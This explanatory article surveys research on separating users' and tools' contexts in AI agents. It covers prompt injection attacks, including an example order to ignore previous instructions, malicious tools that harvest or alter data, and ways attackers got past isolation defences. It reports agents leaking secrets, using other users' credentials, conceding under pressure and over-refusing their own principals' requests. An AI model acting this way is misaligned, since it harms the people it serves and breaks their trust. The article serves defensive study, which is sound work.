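# Separating the contexts of different users and tools inside one AI agent

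## What is an agent's context, and who are its principals?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can call tools, such as email or web search, and act on the results. Its context is all the text the model reads when it produces its next output. One agent often works for several people at once, or for one person with tools and documents that belong to others, and usually everything they contribute ends up in the same context. Computer security has long kept parties who do not trust each other apart with separate accounts, separate processes and file permissions. Whether an agent's context needs similar partitions depends on how material gets into it and whose material it is.

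### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. The program around the model first assembles a prompt from a system message with the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, in a format the program can recognise. Here it requests the emails. The program, not the model, makes the call, appends the emails to the history, and sends the whole history back to the model. The model next requests that the summary be sent to the manager. The program sends it, appends the result, and queries the model again. The model then produces a closing reply to the user, which ends the loop.

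*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent, where a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt in Codex begins with the previous one, unchanged. When the user writes again, the new prompt also includes the earlier messages and tool calls. The prompt grows towards the limit of the model's context window, which is the most text the model can handle in one query. Past a set threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. So a web page that the agent fetched for a task in the morning may still be in the prompt, whole or condensed, when the user asks for something unrelated in the afternoon.

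Messages in the history carry a role. Bolin lists system, developer, user and assistant, from highest to lowest priority, and Costa and colleagues add a role for tool results. But before each query the program turns the conversation into one long string, and the roles become marks inside that string. Nothing outside the model enforces them. As a result, according to the software developer Simon Willison, models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from (Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*).

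A language model produces likely continuations of its entire input, and every token of that input (a token is a word or a piece of one) can contribute to the result. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) concludes from this that all data in the context can influence the agent's next action. In conventional software, by contrast, a processor can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to execute it, and an analyst can trace the path of each value because the program code fixes where it goes. Inside a model, passages influence the output to different degrees, and measuring how much one passage contributed usually requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services do not give. Most passages do not affect most actions, and an email about lunch will not normally redirect a bank transfer, but the program running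 the agent's loop cannot tell which passages did affect an action.

### Principals

Security engineers call the parties in such a system principals. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore the unit of accountability. Writers on AI agents define the word more or less broadly. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents with different owners, reserves it for those on whose behalf an agent acts and to whom it is accountable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts itself, the businesses that build on its models, and end users as principals. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), also includes services and other agents. The broad sense is the useful one for the question of a shared context,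 so here a principal is any person, organisation or service whose authority or information the agent handles. This includes the company behind a calendar tool and a stranger whose email arrives in the inbox, although the stranger has no right to give orders.

Principals come together in one context in three common arrangements, which raise different problems.

**Several users share one agent.** A company assistant might get a question about salary cuts from an engineer and a request for total salary spending from the head of human resources, when only the latter may see the payroll. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's task as an optimisation problem. Each user *i* has a private context, a level of authority and a utility *U<sub>i</sub>*, and the agent should choose the action that maximises the weighted sum Σ *w<sub>i</sub>U<sub>i</sub>*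 among the actions that a policy permits. The policy enforces access control as a hard constraint, so the agent can't show the engineer the payroll, however useful the engineer would find it. Current models have little that corresponds to this. Their training data normally has one user role, and the interfaces tested in the paper had no separate roles for different people. The researchers therefore had to put everyone's messages into a single user message with names attached, and the model had to work out from the text who was speaking.

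**One user's agent relies on tools that others own.** Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has it reviewed, and delivers it to a named recipient. Processing the records on a hosted service discloses them to that service, and delegating the review to another agent discloses the draft to that agent. Permission to read a document does not include permission to pass it on, so each of these steps needs its own authorization. Tool owners also write the descriptions and results that enter the assistant's prompt.

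Even an agent with only one user reads emails, web pages and shared files written by people the user has never met, who may be hostile. Such text can legitimately affect what the agent does, for example by supplying facts for a report. Zhou and Zhang distinguish influencing a decision from granting authority. The agent may use a trusted directory to find the approved recipient's address, but the directory cannot approve a second recipient.

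Real deployments mix the three, and a defence built for one may rest on assumptions that fail in another. For instance, Costa and colleagues assume that user messages and tool descriptions are trusted and public. This is reasonable when an agent has a single user, vetted tools and an inbox that may contain malicious messages, but not when colleagues sharing the agent keep secrets from one another or when a tool's owner is the adversary.

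### Two ways a shared context fails

Confidentiality is the property that information reaches only those allowed to read it. Integrity is the property that untrusted information does not influence actions that require trusted input. Costa and colleagues express both as sets of people: those who may read a piece of data, and those who may have written it. (Their system attaches the sets to data as labels and combines them as the agent works.)

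An agent can leak confidential information even when nobody is attacking it. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee's medical appointment, which the employee may properly share with human resources. A colleague who later asks the same agent when the employee is free needs to know that the employee is busy from ten to eleven, but should not learn why. If both facts are in one context, only the model's judgement keeps the reason out of the reply. Every scenario in the benchmark has cooperative users and a solution that reveals nothing inappropriate, so any leak comes from the agent's ordinary attempts to help. The benchmark records separately whether a fact is appropriate for the task and which users may see it, because an agent can violate either condition while respecting the other. The underlying theory of privacy, called "contextual integrity",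 concerns the proper flow of information and has little to do with integrity in the security sense.

Unwanted influence can arise just as innocently. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to count last year's patients in a database and correctly gets zero. Another user asks for the same count, but defines "last year" as the past twelve months, and correctly gets two. The agent stores that definition in the state it shares across users. When a third user asks the original question, the agent applies the stored definition without telling the user and wrongly answers two. One user's definition has changed another user's result, although nobody has seen anything confidential.

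Costa and colleagues note that restricting who may receive data does not stop hostile text from steering the agent, although it limits what an attacker can achieve that way.

### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection is an attack that deliberately exploits this lack of integrity. The attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Willison coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In the email example above, one message in the inbox might contain an order to ignore previous instructions and send the top email to an outside address. The program appends that message to the history with the others, and the model may then output a request to send the email. Integrity fails first, because a stranger's text determines the action,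 and confidentiality fails as a result.

Some attacks contain no order to the agent. Kim and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The agent finds a fake repository whose guide looks ordinary but includes a command that downloads the attacker's script. They call this data injection. It is a problem for any defence that looks for suspicious instructions, because installation guides consist of instructions and the user asked the agent to carry them out.

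Better models have not removed the problem. Dziemian (2026), writing for the security company Gray Swan, reported a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models without the user noticing. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute helped analyse the data.

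Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for when prompt injection can lead to data theft. An agent is vulnerable if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. The third condition is easy to overlook, because loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link can be enough to send data out. One connector for the code-hosting site GitHub met all three conditions. It could read public issues that anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish changes where an attacker could see them. Willison lists more than a dozen affected products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Slack, and says vendors usually fixed them by blocking the way data could be sent out. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid any setup that meets all three conditions.

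The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent with no private data and no way to send data out can still do damage if it reads untrusted text and has a tool that changes things. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, a poisoned news page leads an agent to delete the user's files.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Researchers commonly measure defences against prompt injection on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with four simulated environments in which an agent calls working tools to read and change a mock inbox, calendar or bank account. It has 97 user tasks (the legitimate requests) and a smaller number of injection tasks (the attacker's goals).

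| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | A user task | An injection task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | Count today's appointments | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | Invite Dora, whose address is on her website | Send Alice a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | Pay a bill stored in a file | Send the attacker as much money as possible |

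Pairing every user task with every injection task in its environment gives 629 security cases. Later versions are larger. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a maintained edition, has 14 injection tasks in the workspace environment alone, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairings. In each case, the attacker's text is somewhere an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as an email body or a web page.

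The two most important scores are the task completion rate, which papers call utility, and the attack success rate. The first is the share of user tasks that the agent finishes when nobody attacks it, and the second is the share of security cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal. Some papers also report a task completion rate under attack. Ordinary code computes all these scores by checking the agent's output and the state of the environment, such as whether money was transferred, because a language model acting as judge might fall for the same injection. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, GPT-4o (2024) completed 69% of tasks and had an attack success rate of 48%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) completed 89% and had an attack success rate of 7%. Inspect Evals, using its own version of the benchmark, measured a success rate of only 31% for the same attack on GPT-4o, so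 figures from different implementations may not be comparable.

AgentDojo tests an agent that serves one user against text written by strangers. It has no second user whose secrets could leak to the first, so it provides little evidence about shared assistants. Its standard attack is a message addressed to the model and signed with the user's name, which says that the attacker's task must be done before the original one. The wording is the same for every defence. Debenedetti and colleagues did not intend this attack to be final and asked others to add attacks that adapt to the defence.

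CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, shows that attacks written for a specific model can succeed far more often than existing ones. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI's staff used some of the workspace tasks to write new attacks for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tested them on the others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate on a set of five injection tasks, from 57% with a single attempt to 80% when the attacker could try 25 times.

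## How often does a shared context leak between principals?

A model that reads everyone's information together could keep it separate by checking who is asking before it answers or acts. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested how reliably models do this and found four kinds of failure. A model can lose track of who said or owns something (wrong attribution). It can disclose one principal's information to another. It can apply one user's preferences or definitions to a different user's request. It can also use one person's authority, such as a stored password, while working for someone else. Wrong attribution often causes the other failures, but a model can also reveal a colleague's salary after correctly identifying whose it is.

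### Wrong attribution

The widest comparison comes from Yang, Zhu and colleagues, who ran 26 models through a benchmark called Muses-Bench. In one scenario, several employees send requests in the same turn, and some conflict. For example, a chief executive might halt work on a new product while an engineer asks for help continuing it. Each person has a stated level of authority. The agent should list the requests it accepts, following the higher authority where two conflict, and then carry out the accepted requests. Its selection score, out of 100, falls when it accepts a request it should have refused or refuses one it should have accepted.

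Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026, each scored 96.9, against 47.0 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024. Scores have not risen steadily, since GPT-5.1 scored 94.5 and its successor GPT-5.2 only 57.1. Carrying out the requests is also harder when users disagree. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% with compatible requests to 86.8% with conflicting ones. Some of that loss may have causes other than confusing one user with another. When the researchers gave four models only the top-ranked user's request, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B improved by 6 and 11 points, but GPT-5.2 barely changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse.

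Meeting scheduling gives clearer evidence of confusion between speakers. The agent had to ask several people about their availability and propose a time that suited everyone required to attend. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 69%. The researchers then tested four models with the same participants and constraints, but had a single organiser answer for everyone. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, and GPT-5.2 went from 63% to 94% when the calendars were available from the start. Another language model played the users in these tests, and using a weaker one lowered success by 3 to 28 points. The differences are therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

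### Disclosure

Muses-Bench also puts the agent in charge of a protected resource, such as a salary database, with a list of people who may see it. Users on and off the list question the agent for up to ten rounds. In some runs, the unauthorized users falsely claim permission, apply pressure or play a role. A privacy score measures how well the agent avoids revealing protected information to unauthorized users, and a utility score measures how well it serves authorized ones.

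GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for utility, so it protected privacy partly by turning away authorized users. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 for privacy and 84.1 for utility. GLM-5.3 came closest to achieving both, with 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for utility.

Average scores can make leaks look rarer than they are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a privacy score of 78 by the end of its conversations, but it had made at least one unauthorized disclosure in 36% of them. GPT-5.2 made no unauthorized disclosures but failed 55% of authorized requests. Privacy scores also fall as a conversation continues. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 by the tenth round, and a test with only one question would have missed most of its leaks.

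The presence of other users affected models in opposite ways. Yang, Zhu and colleagues reran some conversations with the attacker as the only user. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 7 points over a conversation alone with the attacker, compared with 20 points when others were present. GPT-5.2 leaked in 32% of conversations alone with the attacker but leaked nothing when others were present. The protected data was in the agent's context in both versions, so the comparison shows the effect of other speakers but doesn't test whether keeping the data outside that context would help.

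Gupta and colleagues built PiSAs to measure leaks that occur without an attacker. Its 265 workplace scenarios center on decisions such as whether to discharge a hospital patient. In one set of tests, a single agent's context contained every participant's information and a strong instruction to protect privacy. The agent first gathered the facts it treated as relevant, then decided. An inappropriate fact counted as leaked if the agent gathered it in at least one of three runs. GPT-6 Astra leaked 19% of the inappropriate facts, GPT-5.6 Sol 25%, Claude Fable 5.1 40% and Kimi K2.5 50%. These rates include facts that the agent gathered but did not repeat in its final answer, so they probably overstate what a recipient would have read.

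GPT-5.6 Sol passed on only 0.2% of personal facts that had no bearing on the task. However, it passed on 36% of private details attached to a fact it needed, and 43% of facts that seemed relevant to the decision but should not have affected it. A filter for obviously sensitive topics would probably miss many of these leaks.

Persistent memory is another route for leaks. When Gupta and colleagues gave each user a separate agent and then added private and shared memory, the agents sent fewer inappropriate messages to one another. But the leaks moved into the memory store, and the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong user's agent or memory rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instruction. Retrieval can also leak information without any decision by the model. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in the MemLeak experiments, searches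 of a pooled store returned other users' entries.

An agent may also have to keep its principal's information from the person it is talking to. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested agents that take instructions from a principal in one channel and deal with a counterparty in another. The agent reads both channels, but the counterparty never sees the instructions. In one example, a seller asks $15,000 for a car and confides to the agent that she would accept $12,000. When the buyer asks for her lowest price, the agent tells him. It then gives in to an offer of $11,500 and adds that she seems motivated to sell.

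The benchmark counts several harms to the principal besides stating a secret outright: conceding under pressure, hinting that the principal is in a hurry, putting the secret into a draft advertisement, revealing a third party's identity, and refusing the principal's own reasonable requests. Across 13 models and three versions of the prompt, nine models had harm rates of 19.5% or less, while GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B had rates of 54%, 71% and 75%. These rates include refusals, which made up most of the failures for the three models with the highest rates. Those three leaked in only 3% of conversations, compared with 12% for the nine with the lowest harm rates. On fresh test items, the leak rates were 1% and 18%. The counterparty was a language model playing a set character, and a human negotiator could use rapport and kinds of pressure that it did not.

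### One user's conventions applied to another

Yang, Li and colleagues tested whether a GPT-4o agent would apply one user's conventions to another user's tasks, such as counting patients by a previous user's definition of "last year". They wrote 34 conventions that made sense for the user who introduced them, stored each in the agent's shared state, and then gave the agent related tasks from other users. Two sets of tasks used hospital databases, where the agent retrieves stored solutions to earlier questions. A third used a simulated Slack workspace, where the agent reads the whole earlier conversation.

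In the Slack workspace, one user agreed with the agent that the #general channel was for official announcements. When another user later asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which was #general, the agent posted it in #random. A different user had approved skipping messages that contained links, on the grounds that they were usually automated. When someone else then asked for a ranking of users by total messages, the agent left those messages out.

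GPT-4o had completed all the later tasks correctly without the stored conventions. A run counted as contaminated if the convention changed its output, which happened in 60% and 71% of runs on the two hospital databases and in 57% on Slack. The researchers chose tasks that each convention could plausibly affect, so an ordinary office assistant would make these errors less often. Its users might not notice them, though. On one hospital database, 98% of failures were confident wrong answers. On the other, which has a more complicated structure, the agent often produced no answer, and 59% of failures were wrong answers.

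The researchers had a model rewrite each interaction before storage to remove anything specific to the user. This cut contamination from 57% to 6% on Slack, but only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41% on the hospital databases, where the agent also stored the code it had written. For example, the rewriting removed the sentence about rounding costs to whole numbers but left the rounding function in the code. Conventions that shaped a whole procedure were the hardest to remove because no single line contained them.

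### Use of another user's authority

Security researchers call a program a confused deputy if it holds authority from one party and mistakenly uses it for another. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, looked for this error in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which 99 users have accounts that an agent can log in to and change. They separated three events that other evaluations often run together:

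Pr(*S*) = Pr(*E*) × Pr(*B* | *E*) × Pr(*S* | *B*)

*E* (exposure) means that another user's credential reaches the prompt. *B* (behaviour) means that the agent acts in that user's account, and *S* (state) means that the account has changed by the end of the run. The equation holds because, in AppWorld, the agent can enter another user's account only with a credential from its prompt, and the account data the researchers audited can change only through that account's login.

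Agents often saw other people's credentials but rarely used them, so exposure alone would have greatly overstated the danger of this memory. When 763 past logins were pooled in one memory, the five notes retrieved for a task included someone else's credential for 84.7% of the apps the task required. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash used such a credential in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions. When the notes appeared as facts about the current user, it did so in 3 of 60 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30.

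The result changed when the researchers replaced the user's credential for one app with another user's and put it under a heading that labeled it as the user's own. Each of the seven models tested then acted in the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and made changes there in 4 to 15. In a similar run, DeepSeek ignored a note naming the owner and bought earbuds with the other user's saved card. It passed all nine of AppWorld's checks for the task, so an evaluation that looked only at task completion would have counted the run as a success.

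So and colleagues designed this test to provoke misuse, and the agent was arguably following instructions when it used a record labelled as the user's own. When the user's correct credential was listed alongside the wrong one, misuse fell to 1 of 35 runs for DeepSeek and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The danger therefore arises when the memory lacks the user's credential but contains somebody else's. This may not be rare in a pooled store, since for 79.5% of the required apps, every note retrieved belonged to another user.

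Naming the owner in the same sentence as the credential reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 runs, with otherwise identical notes. This worked even when usernames were phone numbers, so the models were not just matching a name to an email address. But when the researchers wrongly named the current user as the owner, misuse returned in 13 to 32 of 35 runs, depending on the model and the wording. Correctly naming the owner makes misuse less likely, but the model can still use the credential.

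### Tools that take or alter each other's data

Tools from different owners usually have no direct access to one another's results. The model passes data between them, and a malicious tool can get that data by listing it as an input. Li, Liao and Cui (2025), in *Les Dissonances*, built such tools for LangChain and Llama-Index, two widely used agent frameworks. One was presented as a format checker for locations, but its input description also included the user's current address, which the agent supplied from the context. Another was presented as a validator of financial data, but it raised the stock prices it received by 10% before returning them.

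To measure how many existing tools were open to this, the researchers wrote a program that generated a malicious companion for each of 66 real tools. The companion's description claimed that it prepared the real tool's input or checked its output. The program tried each companion on five requests and rewrote the description if fewer than three attempts succeeded. For 75% of the tools, the agent called the companion as intended. Of those tools, 72% were open to having their data collected and 68% to having it altered, or roughly half of all tools tested in each case. These figures assume that somebody has already added the malicious tool to the agent, and they don't estimate how often that happens.

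*ContextLeak* (2026) extends the attack to the user's prompt, the conversation history and the list of other tools. The researchers trained a model to write malicious tools against an agent running Qwen3-8B. Agents running other models also often chose those tools and passed them text close to the original context, so an attacker who can get a tool installed may not need to know which model the agent runs. The length of the user's prompt made little difference to the results.

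### What stronger models and explicit instructions change

Newer models are generally better at deciding whose request takes priority, but they have improved less consistently at avoiding disclosure. On PiSAs, Kimi K3 leaked less than Kimi K2.5 (37% against 50%), but Qwen3.8-Max did no better than the smaller Qwen3.6-27B (43% and 42%). Claude Fable 5.1 completed the most tasks correctly but leaked twice as much as GPT-6 Astra. In the credential test, GPT-6 Sol had the highest misuse rate when the record named no owner (33 of 35 runs). But when a note gave only the weaker hint that the login came from an earlier session, GPT-6 Sol never acted in the wrong account, while Claude Sonnet 5 did in 20 of 35 runs. Nobody has repeated the contamination experiments of *No Attacker Needed* on newer models in the same setting, so it is unknown whether those models would carry over fewer conventions.

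Three of the studies measured the effect of adding explicit rules to the prompt.

| Study and added text | Score | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So and colleagues: use a stored credential only if it belongs to the requester | Runs with misuse, of 35 | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 31 | 13 |
| | | GPT-5.4 | 28 | 18 |
| | | Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 25 |
| Li and Shi: seven rules on loyalty to the principal | Harm rate | Qwen3-32B | 25% | 12% |
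| | | Claude Sonnet | 19% | 22% |
| | | GPT-5 | 63% | 71% |
| Yang, Zhu and colleagues: a register of verified identities and a procedure for conflicts | Accuracy when requests conflict | Qwen3-30B | 60% | 68% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 68% |

The loyalty figures come from single runs, so small differences among them may be noise. Across all nine models with low harm rates, the rules made no reliable difference, but they made the models that already refused too much refuse more. Li and Shi also tried several ways of training small models to be more loyal, and none reduced both leaks and unnecessary refusals more than the others did. They see a related trade-off in Anthropic's account of its models, in which training Claude Opus 4.7 to withstand adversarial agents contributed to dishonest behaviour, and Claude Opus 4.8, without that training, was easier to scam.

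Marking individual items worked better than general rules. Putting the owner's name beside a password worked far better than an instruction to respect ownership. In Li and Shi's tests, the loyalty rules led an agent to refuse its own principal's requests in 9 of 12 cases, and tagging each message with who would read the reply cut this to 3. Both results suggest that models use information about identity fairly well when it is next to the relevant item. But the program around the model has to supply that information, and the model has to act on it every time.

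### A live exposure between customers

In June 2025 the project-management company Asana told customers that a new AI feature might have leaked data between their accounts. The feature, a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), let people query their Asana projects from assistants such as ChatGPT. MCP is a standard way of connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Asana said a bug could have "exposed certain information from your Asana domain to other Asana MCP users" (quoted in UpGuard, 2025).

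Lyons reported in The Register that Asana launched the server on 1 May, found the flaw on 4 June, and kept the feature offline from 5 to 17 June. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reported Asana's estimate that the incident affected about 1,000 customers. The data at risk included task details, comments and uploaded files, limited to what each user of the server had permission to see. No outside attacker was involved. Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025) reported that the company said it had fixed the problem in its code and asked customers to check their logs for information that was not theirs.

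Asana did not publish details of the error, but it attributed the fault to its server and gave no indication that a model had misjudged what to reveal. An assistant connected to the server could have received another company's data in what looked like an ordinary tool result. Separating principals outside the model avoids relying on the model's judgement, but the code that separates them must then be correct for every customer.

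## What happens when each user or tool gets a fully separate context?

The simplest remedy is to give each principal a separate history, memory and set of tool results, so the model never reads two principals' material together. It then doesn't have to work out whose information it is reading or whose instructions to follow.

This remedy aims at a property called noninterference: what one user does cannot change what another user sees. Let *h* be the sequence of everything that all users have done, and let *h*<sub>−*u*</sub> be the same sequence with user *u*'s actions removed. For every other user *v*, noninterference requires

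*output<sub>v</sub>*(*h*) = *output<sub>v</sub>*(*h*<sub>−*u*</sub>)

A language model's output is partly random, so for an agent the two sides must give each output the same probability. If they do, *v* can learn nothing about *u* through the agent, and *u* cannot alter the agent's work for *v*. This rules out leaks, borrowed conventions and hostile instructions, including kinds that no benchmark has tested.

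### One context per user

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies noninterference in a security framework called SEAgent. The paper models an agent as a function of its context and new events, such as a query or a tool result. If neither the context nor the new events contain anything from *u*, the agent's output cannot depend on *u*, even if the model is easy to fool.

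SEAgent gives each user a separate context, a separate store of past queries and tool results called SEMemory, and a separate System View, which is a graph of which tools, databases and agents have passed information to one another during the current request. After each request, SEAgent clears the context and the graph. When the user makes another request, a second model picks the relevant entries from SEMemory, and SEAgent copies them unchanged into the new context and redraws the graph to show where they came from. If users shared SEMemory, this step could put one user's history into another's context, and if they shared the graph, one user's web search could make the system block another's harmless request.

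Ji and colleagues show why separate contexts are needed, using the example of a smart home that serves an owner and a guest. They put the owner's request to read recent messages in the same prompt as the guest's order to ignore previous instructions and open the front door. The attack remained practical even against SecAlign, a defence that trains the model to resist injected instructions. With separate contexts, the guest's order would not have entered the owner's conversation.

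The guest can still reach the owner's context through a tool. When the owner asks to hear the messages that guests have left, the guest's text arrives as a tool result. Strict noninterference would forbid this, so the owner could never hear from a guest. SEAgent permits the flow and relies on rules about the graph to limit the damage, such as one that blocks sensitive actions after the agent reads unverified outside content. Ji and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0% against poisoned tool results, poisoned databases, untrusted agents and confused deputies. They rely on the separation itself to defend against orders typed by a hostile user.

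Users with separate contexts may still share the system that runs the model. To save computation, providers often reuse stored intermediate results when two requests begin with the same text. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in the MCP ecosystem, describes research in which this reuse leaked prompts between customers. Some serving software can keep a separate cache of these results for each customer, which prevents this kind of leak but saves less computation.

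### One context per application

Separating contexts by user does not protect one person's tools from each other. In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) proposed separating the tools, much as web browsers run different sites in different processes. In a shared context, a ride-hailing application's instructions could make the model inflate a competitor's fares whenever the user compares prices. The model might also accidentally pass a travel application the personal data it collected for a symptom checker, because both applications requested "personal data".

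IsolateGPT gives each application its own model instance and context, called a spoke. A central hub receives the user's query, selects the applications needed, and sends each spoke its part of the work along with any earlier conversation it needs. Spokes cannot contact one another directly. If the email application needs a file from the cloud drive, it sends a request in a fixed format to the hub, which passes the request on with the user's permission.

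In 2024 Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with an otherwise similar agent without isolation. IsolateGPT blocked the attacks they tried and matched the other agent's functionality on benchmarks that included tasks with several cooperating applications. Isolation added less than 30% to the running time for about three-quarters of the queries.

Later tests were less favourable to IsolateGPT. Ji and colleagues found that it completed up to 34% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent and raised false alarms in up to 20% of tasks that used several tools. They were comparing it with their own system, and they used different tasks from the 2024 evaluation. IsolateGPT treats any tool call outside the hub's original plan as a possible attack, so an agent that changes its plan for a good reason can set off an alarm. This may explain part of the difference.

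They also found two ways to get past the isolation. The hub is a language model with a single context, and when a poisoned database entry reached it, the hub followed the hidden instruction and opened the front door. For plans with several steps, the hub also starts a general spoke, tied to no particular application, to handle the intermediate work. In one test, the homeowner asked the agent to read a message and then grant access to a new guest. The message was poisoned, and when it entered the general spoke, the spoke opened the door without triggering an alarm.

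Both weaknesses occurred where IsolateGPT combines material from different sources. A design can't simply leave out such places, because users install several applications partly to combine them. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) gives two examples, planning a trip with a flight application and a calendar, and comparing prices from a hotel application and a rewards application. It attributes the decision to let ChatGPT's applications share a single context to the value of such combinations, and argues that complete isolation would make them impossible. IsolateGPT shows that a mediator can allow many of these combinations, but the mediator itself then needs protection. One approach is to have a quarantined model with no tools read the untrusted text.

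### Only the data the task needs

Another way to separate principals is to limit what enters the context. In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) considered an agent that holds a user's personal data and talks to an outside party, such as a restaurant taking a booking. The restaurant needs a name, a phone number and perhaps a food allergy, but not the rest of the user's medical history. If the whole profile is in the context, the outside party can try to change what the model treats as appropriate to share. In one attack, the outside party claimed that aliens were invading and that it needed the user's information to save the Earth.

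AirGapAgent splits the work between two models. The first, called the minimiser, reads the user's task and full profile and selects the items that the task requires. A second model then starts talking to the outside party, with access to only those items. Nothing the outside party says can reach the minimiser. If the conversation requires something that the minimiser did not select, the agent has to ask the user.

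An ordinary agent running Gemini Ultra protected 94% of private data, but only 45% when attacked with a single hostile question. AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attack, though it was slightly worse at answering legitimate questions. The few remaining leaks came from the minimiser's misjudgements, which an attacker could not make worse. However, the test was simple, because the profiles were synthetic lists of labelled facts and each conversation had one question and one answer. Selecting the relevant parts of a real mailbox is harder, and a longer task is more likely to need information that nobody foresaw.

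Later research gives another reason to keep data out of the context instead of telling the model not to reveal it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested whether an adversary could tell from a model's output if a given fact had been in its context. The model carried out tasks with random sets of 15 facts about a user in its context. In one example, the adversary did better than chance on a fact the output never mentioned. A filter that searches replies for secrets would miss this kind of leak, but a fact that never enters the context cannot affect the reply.

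*What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) applies the same idea to long-term memory. Its system searches a copy of the user's memories that has substitutes in place of private values. It keeps the exact values in a protected store and must get the user's consent before restoring the ones a task needs.

### Separate memories

An agent's memory can undo the separation of its contexts, because whatever a memory search returns goes into the prompt. Most memory systems search by meaning. They convert each entry and the query into lists of numbers, then return the entries whose numbers are closest to the query's. Closeness depends on the topic, regardless of who owns the entry, so if two customers have both discussed a disputed invoice, a question from one may bring up the other's entry.

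In the MemLeak experiments, which used synthetic users, any one of three measures blocked this kind of leak, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*: partitioning the store, filtering the search by owner, or checking the owner of each returned entry before the model reads it. The survey defines the goal they share as

*R*(*q*, *π*, *M*) ⊆ {*m* ∈ *M* : *π* ∈ scope(*m*)}

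Here *R* is the set of entries the system returns when principal *π* queries memory *M* with *q*, and scope(*m*) is the set of principals who may read entry *m*. A principal should receive only entries whose scope includes that principal, whatever the query. The three measures enforce this rule at different points, so they fail in different ways.

Partitioning the store gives each user a separate index, so a search of one index cannot find entries in another. Even if an attacker writes a query to resemble another user's document, the search won't return that document. The remaining risk is that the software opens the wrong index, for example because it has misidentified the user.

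**Filtering by owner** keeps all entries in one store, labels each with its owner, and limits every search by that label. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) reports that Mem0, a memory service for agents, works this way, with identifiers for the user, agent, session and application. A filter protects only the searches that apply it correctly. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a system that blocked all 80 attempts to cross between separate groups of agents. But inside a single customer's account, searches by meaning returned entries the searching agent had no right to see in 44% of 164 attempts. They also missed 4 of 28 entries the agent was allowed to see.

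Enforcing the filter in one place outside the agents removes some of this risk. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) describes a memory layer in which an agent can see an entry only if the agent owns it or the entry is marked as shared. No agent can bypass the rule by leaving out its own filtering code. In 450 tests in which every entry was private, no agent saw another's data. The protection still depends on the layer correctly identifying the requesting agent.

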